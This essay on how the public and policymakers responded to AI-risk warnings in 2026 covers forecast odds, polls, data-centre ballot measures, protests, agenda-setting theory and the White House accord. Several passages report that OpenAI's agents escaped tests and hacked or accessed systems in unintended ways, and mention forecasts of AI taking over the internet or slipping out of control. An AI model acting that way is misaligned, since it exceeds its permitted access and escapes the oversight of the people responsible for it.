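Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent confident in a forecaster, and the predicted event doesn't happen by the stated date. That confidence falls only to about 47 percent if the forecaster gave the event a 10 percent chance (0.9 ÷ 1.9), but to about 5 percent if the forecaster gave it 95 percent (0.05 ÷ 1.05). Most of the recent warnings are closer to the 10 percent case. Hubinger said above 10 percent, which humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute, and Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone.

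Axios notes that people inside AI laboratories may use "a 10 percent chance of doom" as shorthand for great uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as a safety alarm, because nobody would board a plane with those odds. By 2036 many people may have forgotten the odds and remember only that someone at Anthropic said AI would kill them.

Some evidence suggests that stating the probability helps. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that sometimes raised false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range around a statistic,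 such as an unemployment figure, lowered people's trust in it only slightly. Neither experiment involved a danger that comes at most once, and LeClerc and Joslyn's participants got feedback after every decision.

When a forecaster gives an event a low probability, such as 10 percent, listeners can hardly ever show that the forecast was wrong. The usual remedy is to check many forecasts together, since about one in ten events that someone rates at 10 percent should happen. This requires numerical forecasts about smaller and earlier events than extinction, which would leave nobody to credit a correct forecast. Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet by September 2027 is early enough to check, but he gave no probability, so it will be hard to say how wrong he was if it doesn't happen.

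## How far worry leads to action

Most Americans polled in autumn 2026 said AI was dangerous, but very few ranked it as their top concern, and protests against advanced AI have been small. The largest public response was to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Voters in dozens of places restricted them in November, it seems mainly because of their local effects.

### Why worried people may do nothing

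Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said of AI, in an Associated Press interview that the Los Angeles Times published. Fear-appeal researchers would call this low perceived efficacy, but he may be right that he can't control it.

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. People who stay at home also benefit if a campaign succeeds, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a million active citizens could lower that to 9 percent. On average, each of them would reduce the risk by one in 100 million (0.01 ÷ 1,000,000). That is roughly the risk of death for each mile driven on American roads, so for someone who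 cared only about her own survival, driving across town to a protest would add more risk than her activism removed. Someone who cared about everybody would have a strong reason to go, because a reduction of one in 100 million across 8 billion people saves 80 lives on average.

Few people do such calculations, but many assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard another participant apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear it. A citizen who knows that hundreds of researchers work on AI safety has more reason than those students had to assume that others are handling the problem. The comparison is loose, though, because the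 students knew exactly what to do, which was to find the experimenter.

People who fear superintelligence often have no obvious step to take. An opponent of a new factory can go to the planning meeting, but someone worried about superintelligence has to work out whom to write to, what to ask for, and whether any of it matters if another country keeps developing AI. Choosing a party doesn't settle it either, because most Americans don't trust one party more than the other on AI. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about 4 in 10 trusted neither party on the issue and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally.

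### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary of the same AP-NORC poll, reports that about 8 in 10 adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About as many want it to prioritise protecting workers. Questions like these are a poor guide to what people will act on, because a respondent can call everything a priority.

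Open questions that ask people to name a single problem are a better test of salience, because people have to choose between issues. In the month after the 11 September 2001 attacks, 46 percent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). By August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face breach, the leading concerns were the economy and the government.

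Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Twenty-nine percent named economic issues, 9 percent government ethics and 7 percent immigration. Pew listed every answer that reached 4 percent, and AI was not among them. The low figure is unsurprising, because the interviews ended on 12 July, before the public knew about the breach. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that in an October NBC News poll, taken after the warnings by Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei, only 3 percent of voters said that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country.

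Many more respondents chose AI when they could pick several issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote, and 35 percent included AI. By comparison, 85 percent included the economy, 69 percent health care and 64 percent the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that Gallup's October ranking also put the economy, health care and Iran at the top. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished the day before the election, 48 percent of registered voters named the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026).

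| What respondents said | Poll | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guardrails are important | Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 91% | EconoTimes |
| Limiting data-centre construction is very important or the most important issue | Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October–2 November | 42% | *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* |
| AI is among the most important issues for my vote | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 35% | EconoTimes |
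| Data-centre construction is extremely important to my vote | Gallup, 1–19 October | 30% | EconoTimes |
| AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% | Reason |

The 91 percent and the 3 percent both come from real polls, so a campaigner could quote one and an AI lobbyist the other. The lower figures are better guides to how people vote, because a ballot, like the questions that produced those figures, forces a choice. But the 3 percent figure doesn't mean that the other 97 percent of voters are indifferent. Fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February, and a voter struggling to afford fuel could rank AI fourth and still care about it a good deal. NBC's question may also miss some people who fear superintelligence, since they might not think of data centres as the problem.

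AI ranks higher among people's concerns when they look further ahead. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Many described situations in which AI "takes control". The time frame may explain much of the contrast with the American election polls, since people can easily put off worrying about a danger they expect within five years until after the next election.

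In April 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Only 6 percent included AI or data centres, while 93 percent included inflation. The staff were right about inflation, but few expected data centres to become as prominent as they did.

### Data centres in the November midterms

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be a global centre for Google's AI data centres. During the 2026 campaign he made Texas the second state to pause data centre construction. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also changed his position and told voters he had heard their objections, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas,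 Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, and their platforms included a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Voters could act most directly through 41 local ballot measures, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. The side opposed to data centres won all but two, according to Reason, or all but one, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, whose count includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. This success rate of at least 95 percent doesn't measure national opinion, because people put such measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong.

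More than half of voters in the exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote. This is consistent with NBC's 3 percent, because a voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) makes this distinction and says that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Big majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but they mainly voted Republican anyway.

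It is hard to say whether opposition to data centres won votes for Democrats. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo, 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Of those opponents, 48 percent intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Part of that 23-point lead arises because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres (76 percent did, compared with 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans). If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats, independents and Republicans, if Democrats and Republicans all voted for their own party and if independents split evenly, Democrats would lead by 12 points among opponents even if data centres affected nobody's vote.

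The researchers report that the link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. That makes a real effect more likely but doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, someone angry about her electricity bill might oppose the data centre she blames for it and vote against the party in power, but she would have voted the same way even if nobody had planned a data centre. In Ohio's Senate race, where data centres were a campaign issue, those who opposed one in their community voted for the winning Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). Brown also led by a wide margin among people who rated the economy badly.

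Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been more willing to run such advertisements, in which case the advertisements didn't cause the poor results. The Democratic victory had many other causes. AP's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* reports that about half of voters wanted substantial change in how the country is run, and roughly 3 in 10 wanted complete upheaval.

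Groups with a stake in the results commissioned their own surveys. Climate Power, a climate campaign group, announced that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned a YouGov Blue survey that ran from 13 to 17 November. Such polls can be done well, but the sponsor has a say in the questions and can choose which answers to publicise. People interviewed ten days after an election also know who won and have read commentators' explanations, which can influence how they explain their own vote.

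### Local costs or advanced AI

In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents gave environmental damage, such as the use of scarce water, as a reason for opposing data centres. Fifteen percent cited noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent cited higher utility costs. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, including one who wanted the technology "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale. The respondents answered in their own words, without suggested reasons. Distrust of AI was a motive for some respondents, but only a minority, and distrusting AI is very different from fearing that it will cause extinction.

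A Talking Points Memo opinion piece on Politico's extinction poll treats opposition to data centres and fear of AI as separate feelings about the same industry. They may not be so separate, since CBS News found that voters' views of data centres were connected to their views of AI. Someone who dislikes AI for several reasons may cite the water supply because that is the reason a zoning board will listen to. Still, if fear of superintelligence were the main motive for opposing data centres, more people would probably mention it when asked.

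Data centres are easier to act against than superintelligence. Residents know where the building will go, who has to approve it and when to turn up, and a few hundred votes can stop it. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, as saying that public acceptance of AI is tested once it has "a physical address". This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that concrete harms mobilise people better than the risk of extinction does. It is less clear that blocking data centres will affect the development of advanced AI, because a company refused permission in one county can build in the next, or abroad. Enough refusals, however, would make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

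AI companies and investors also tried to influence the result. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers that include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state regulation of AI. On the other side, Anthropic backed Public First Action, which is unrelated to the polling firm Public First. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that the well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. This is some evidence that campaign money has limits, but only weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence, because candidates win and lose for many reasons.

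### Petitions and protests

The largest counts of people acting on advanced AI are petition signatures, which take less than a minute each. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause collected more than 30,000. Its Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement within weeks. If those 100,000 were all American adults, they would make up about one in 2,600 adults in the country.

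When the White House invited comments on its plans for AI policy in early 2025, it received more than 10,000. Many commenters were concerned about copyright, so the total is a poor measure of how many people wrote because they feared catastrophe.

Far fewer people have protested. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. About 60 people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. In February 2026 PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, led a march through the same part of London, and MIT Technology Review put the turnout at a couple of hundred. A handful of people have gone on hunger strike. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted for weeks outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, and others held a similar strike outside DeepMind.

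Turnout at protests is a better measure of action than the membership of a group like PauseAI, since joining an online chat group takes little effort. But all these protests took place before the Hugging Face breach, so they can't show whether the warnings of autumn 2026 led more people to protest.

People who sympathise with a cause may stay away from protests for reasons other than indifference. In 1983 the Dutch social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied a community near Amsterdam around the time of a national demonstration against nuclear cruise missiles. About three quarters of residents sympathised with the cause, around one in ten intended to go and about 4 percent went. Many sympathisers had never heard from an organiser, and others met practical obstacles such as illness or work. The demonstration still drew roughly half a million people, making it one of the largest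 in Dutch history. A movement can therefore be very successful even when 19 out of 20 of its supporters stay at home, and AI protests may be small partly because few people are organising them.

The Dutch figures also give campaigners reason to be wary of surveys in which people say they would protest, since more than half of those who intended to go did not. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions to do something, such as exercise. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. Most of those behaviours were under the person's own control. Intentions to act on AI might lead to action even less often, because the person also needs an organisation, an event to attend or a legislator who replies.

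### A film about nuclear war that 100 million people watched

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and the slow deaths of the survivors. Supporters of a nuclear freeze (a halt to the building of new weapons by both superpowers) hoped it would turn the public against the arms race, and conservatives feared it would. Because the date was announced in advance, researchers could question people before the broadcast and again afterwards.

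William Adams of George Washington University and his colleagues ran national telephone surveys just before and immediately after the film and found almost no change in opinions on nuclear arms policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also compared attitudes before and after the broadcast, taking account of whether people had watched. The film affected how much viewers thought about nuclear war more than what they wanted the government to do about it.

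One explanation is that viewers already believed most of what the film showed. Nearly everyone thought nuclear war would be horrific, and a voter who supported a strong arsenal because she thought it would prevent such a war could watch the film and keep her opinion. The surveys also couldn't capture every effect. Weeks of publicity may have changed minds before the first survey, and a survey taken the day after the film couldn't detect a viewer who joined a campaign the following spring. Without a comparison group that had avoided both the film and the publicity, researchers couldn't fully separate their effects.

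Coxon's resignation posts reached about as many people as the film, and many of those people already worried about AI. But nuclear war had been familiar for decades when the film aired, whereas plenty of Americans in 2026 were still forming a view of superintelligence, so a warning about it had more room to change minds. On 12 June 1982, well over a year before the broadcast, around a million people gathered in New York for nuclear disarmament. They were already afraid of nuclear war, and the freeze movement brought them there with a short, clear demand and years of work by churches, unions and local groups.

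### Private decisions and anxiety

People who do nothing political about AI may still change their own plans. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American workers in Gallup's 2026 survey worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup asked the same question both times, so this is fairly good evidence of a rise. Nearly three quarters of workers still did not have that worry, in a year when most Americans expected AI to eliminate many jobs, so people evidently expect the lost jobs to be someone else's.

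Chapman University's fear survey is weaker evidence that anxiety has grown. Two fears about AI entered its top ten for the first time in 2026, but that was also the first year the researchers asked specifically about AI, according to the Greek site Gazzetta. Fears of AI replacing people at work and of AI harming personal relationships both ranked in the top 25, Marketplace reports. None of these questions measures whether the fear disrupts people's sleep, work or health.

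Students' choice of degree offers some evidence of whether worry about AI changes behaviour. Undergraduate enrolment in computer science across the University of California fell by 3 percent in 2024 and by 6 percent in 2025, after many years of growth. Choosing a degree has lasting consequences, so the decline is stronger evidence than a survey answer would be. But worry about AI may not explain the whole decline, because software companies had also been laying people off for unrelated reasons, and some students moved to new degrees in AI.

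It is harder to tell whether worry affects decisions about having children. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and about four in ten said it made them hesitant to have children. Many of those who were hesitant will probably still become parents. No comparable survey seems to exist for AI, let alone data on whether worry about it affects births.

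Saving is easier to study because expectations about the future should affect interest rates. Someone who expects to be either dead or far richer in ten years has little reason to save, so if many people thought this, fewer would lend and long-term interest rates would rise. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and concluded from the low rates at the time that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either expected less economic growth or saw less chance of catastrophe or extreme abundance. Bond traders are not the general public, and those releases came before the warnings of 2026. But yields should have risen if many people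 with money had started to act as though the world might end or become immensely rich by 2030.

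## How urgent warnings reach the policy agenda

Few people protested about advanced AI in 2026, and hardly any voters called it the country's main problem. Yet on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, President Trump gathered leaders of the biggest American AI companies at the White House to sign a safety agreement. AI had reached the policy agenda, the set of issues that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. An issue can reach the agenda without producing a law, and this agreement imposed no legal duties.

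### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why officials take up some issues and ignore others that are just as serious. He interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s and published his theory in 1984. He described three "streams" that develop largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that needs action. In the policy stream, specialists draft and argue over proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

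An issue has its best chance of reaching the agenda when the streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Windows soon close, so it helps to have a proposal ready. In mid-September 2026, AI agents had recently escaped from tests and an election was seven weeks away. Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, as Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation.

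Kingdon also noticed that some people, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, promote a favourite proposal for years while they wait for a problem to attach it to. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, won a seat in Congress in November 2026. His plans for federal law include independently verified safety standards and protection for whistleblowers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In December a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all work on frontier AI, the most advanced models. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the group modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

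Sudden events often create an opportunity for policy change. Thomas Birkland, who in the 1990s studied how disasters affect Congress, defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. For example, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled some 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing since the 1970s about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident.

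The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition fairly well, although it did little damage. Even an alarming forecast doesn't fit it, because nothing has happened yet. That may be why officials who wanted action in autumn 2026 talked so much about the breach.

After a law passes, we can use Kingdon's theory to say that a policy window was open, but the theory gives no reliable way to tell in advance whether one is open.

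### How attention rises and fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and campaigners care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. Next, people discover what a solution would cost and who profits from things as they are. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and interest declines. Finally, most people ignore the issue for a long time, though interest occasionally revives.

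Downs thought problems were most likely to go through a cycle of public alarm and fading interest if they don't hurt most people in daily life and solving them would threaten a powerful group. Catastrophic AI risk meets both conditions. But AI companies release new models every few months, and a new accident can restart the cycle at any time. Downs also pointed out that the organisations governments create when public alarm is highest usually outlast it and keep working on the problem.

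Researchers often measure official attention by counting bills. The number of AI-related bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440 percent, and 14 became law. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,247 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023.

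These counts show that legislators were talking about AI far more, but introducing a bill takes little effort. Only 7 percent of the state bills became law, and many of those dealt with subjects such as deepfakes in political advertising. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a list of lawmakers' public promises, as of late 2026, to investigate technology companies. The promises cover AI companies, chips, data centres, surveillance and much else. But the list mainly shows what the incoming committee chairs plan to do, so we can't use it to judge whether attention rose after the breach.

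### How far policy follows public opinion

In 1983 Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared 357 shifts in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979 with what governments did afterwards. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43 percent of cases and in the opposite direction in 22 percent, and in most of the rest it didn't change. When policy did change, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. This figure could overstate the public's influence, because politicians also persuade voters.

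Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. They reported in 2014 that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for what the rich and interest groups wanted. Changes that 80 percent of the public favoured happened only about 43 percent of the time. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in 2017 that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often than the middle-income group. Average citizens therefore often get what they want, though perhaps because richer people want it too.

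How much attention an issue gets also matters. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state policy on 39 policies in the American states. Policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but did so more often on issues that people paid attention to.

This helps explain what Congress did about AI in 2026. Large majorities wanted caution, but few voters ranked AI near the top of their concerns, while data centres affected their electricity bills. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Crowell & Moring report that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and have energy regulators protect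 consumers from the costs of data centres. No bill on the safety of advanced models had got that far.

### What officials think

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials across the United States in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. The margin of error on that change is about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain it. Support among Republicans rose from 43 to 68 percent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84 percent. The share of officials who expected AI to have bad effects up to 2100 also rose, from 35 to 55 percent.

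ChatGPT and the letter calling for a six-month pause both came out between the two surveys, and the Statement on AI Risk came out while the second was under way. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. Their results do show that officials can change their minds quickly, and that people can agree about a problem and still disagree about what to do. Republicans and Democrats expected similar harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats supported more of the proposed remedies.

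Of the county and town officials surveyed, 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not. Most thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, but many of them were probably wrong, given the fights over data centres since then. There seems to be no comparable published survey of members of Congress that covers their views on advanced AI both before and after the breach.

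### The 2023 letters and the safety institutes

The British government was already interested in advanced AI when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. Earlier that month, the government had announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, mainly to build British expertise. A week after the letter, ministers published a white paper that proposed no new AI law and discussed catastrophic risks only briefly.

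The British government's emphasis changed within weeks. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. After the Statement on AI Risk came out on 30 May, he told the public that the government was looking at this very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Ian Hogarth, who had recently written in the Financial Times that the race towards "God-like AI" had to slow down, became chairman of the taskforce.

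None of the main results of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 was legally binding. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, but could withdraw from the agreement. Britain turned its AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the United States announced its own institute, and other countries followed. The institutes could test models if companies cooperated, but couldn't stop a release.

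In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies. President Biden added one binding duty on 30 October, signing an executive order that required developers to report to the government when they trained models above a set size. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

By then attention had moved on, much as Downs would have expected. The next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, replaced the "safety" in Bletchley's title with "action". Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about opportunity. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June. Both organisations survived and kept their testing staff, which fits Downs's observation that institutions outlast the alarm.

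The European Commission proposed the EU's binding AI Act in April 2021, so the letters can't have started it. In November 2023, at the height of the alarm, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the act's rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that companies would enforce themselves. They didn't fully succeed, but all three had just signed the Bletchley declaration and were evidently still reluctant to turn it into law.

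### From the breach to the new Congress

The table lists the main national and international steps between the July breach and early December 2026, with one city hearing.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Employees of AI companies publish their letter | None |
| 23 September | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar present a bill to ban superintelligence | None unless it passes |
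| 23 September | Sam Altman and Dario Amodei brief the UN Security Council | None |
| 25 September | The US and China announce an AI dialogue | None |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| 4 October | Trump names a head for a new federal AI task force | None |
| 5 October | New York City Council holds a hearing on AI risk | None |
| 16 November | US Commerce Department tightens chip rules | Binding |
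| 19 November | Trump and Xi Jinping agree on human control of military AI | Unwritten |
| 3 December | The White House and the companies set dates under the accord | Voluntary |

The only binding step in the table, meant to keep advanced chips from China, closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power through data centres in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that it came amid a scandal over suspected Chinese spying on the chip-maker Nvidia, and it had little to do with AI escaping human control.

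The bill from Sanders and Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, is the most far-reaching of the proposals. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls "the corporate death penalty". Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. It was still in committee after the midterms.

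The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States can veto them. The day before Altman and Amodei spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he prefers it to a term containing "artificial".

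OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. Trump called it "morally binding", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator and give an independent board committee responsibility for the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method.

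The companies later accepted some deadlines. They agreed to have the internal team and outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a weaker promise about the first board committee meetings, which they "will aim to" hold by the end of January.

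In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans to share methods of testing models before release and discuss how to preserve human control, but he didn't say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, 2026, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the next week. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

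In the midterms, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The electricity bill attracted that kind of support in the Senate, but nothing suggests that a pause on AI development could.

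Democrats also disagree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, did not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. The Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should replace state ones. A new bipartisan House caucus with more than two dozen members plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

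### Did alarm cause these results?

Much of the AI policy that people discussed in autumn 2026 was already under way before that autumn's warnings, so those warnings did not start it. California passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York did so in December. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, with provisions on incident reports and independent audits. In the same month Trump signed an executive order on voluntary sharing of new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Illinois signed its frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, before the public knew of the Hugging Face breach. The warnings of 2023 to 2025 may have helped to start these efforts.

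Some of the later steps show the effect of the breach. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents in early September when they asked their leaders to speed up pending bills. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified his bill by listing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Politicians can cite an event to promote something they already wanted, so their stated reasons are only moderate evidence of the breach's effect.

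The accord's wording is better evidence. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which is what OpenAI's agents had done. Without the breach, a one-page document would probably not have included that promise. The influence of forecasts, such as Coxon's fear that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, is much harder to find in the text.

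Alarm also seems to have sped up existing plans. In mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to move faster on a state law about independent oversight of AI companies. The British taskforce already existed when the extinction warnings came in 2023, and its purpose changed afterward. Alarm did not create a binding law from scratch within a few months in either case.

The diplomatic results are harder to attribute. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding applies a similar idea to military decisions more broadly, so the two governments might have reached it without the breach. The incident channel matches the summer's events more closely, but governments have set up hotlines for other dangers since 1963, when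 the United States and the Soviet Union set one up after the Cuban missile crisis.

We could be more certain if we knew what officials would have done without the alarm. The Hugging Face breach, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and a national election all happened within four months, and no other country had one of these without the others.

### The same short timeline as a reason to speed up

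In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, which was among the earliest forecasts in the public debate, and concluded that the United States had to stay ahead of China and guard its AI laboratories' secrets far better. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner's former colleague, expected AGI on a similar timeline, but in *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, humanity survives because AI development slows down.

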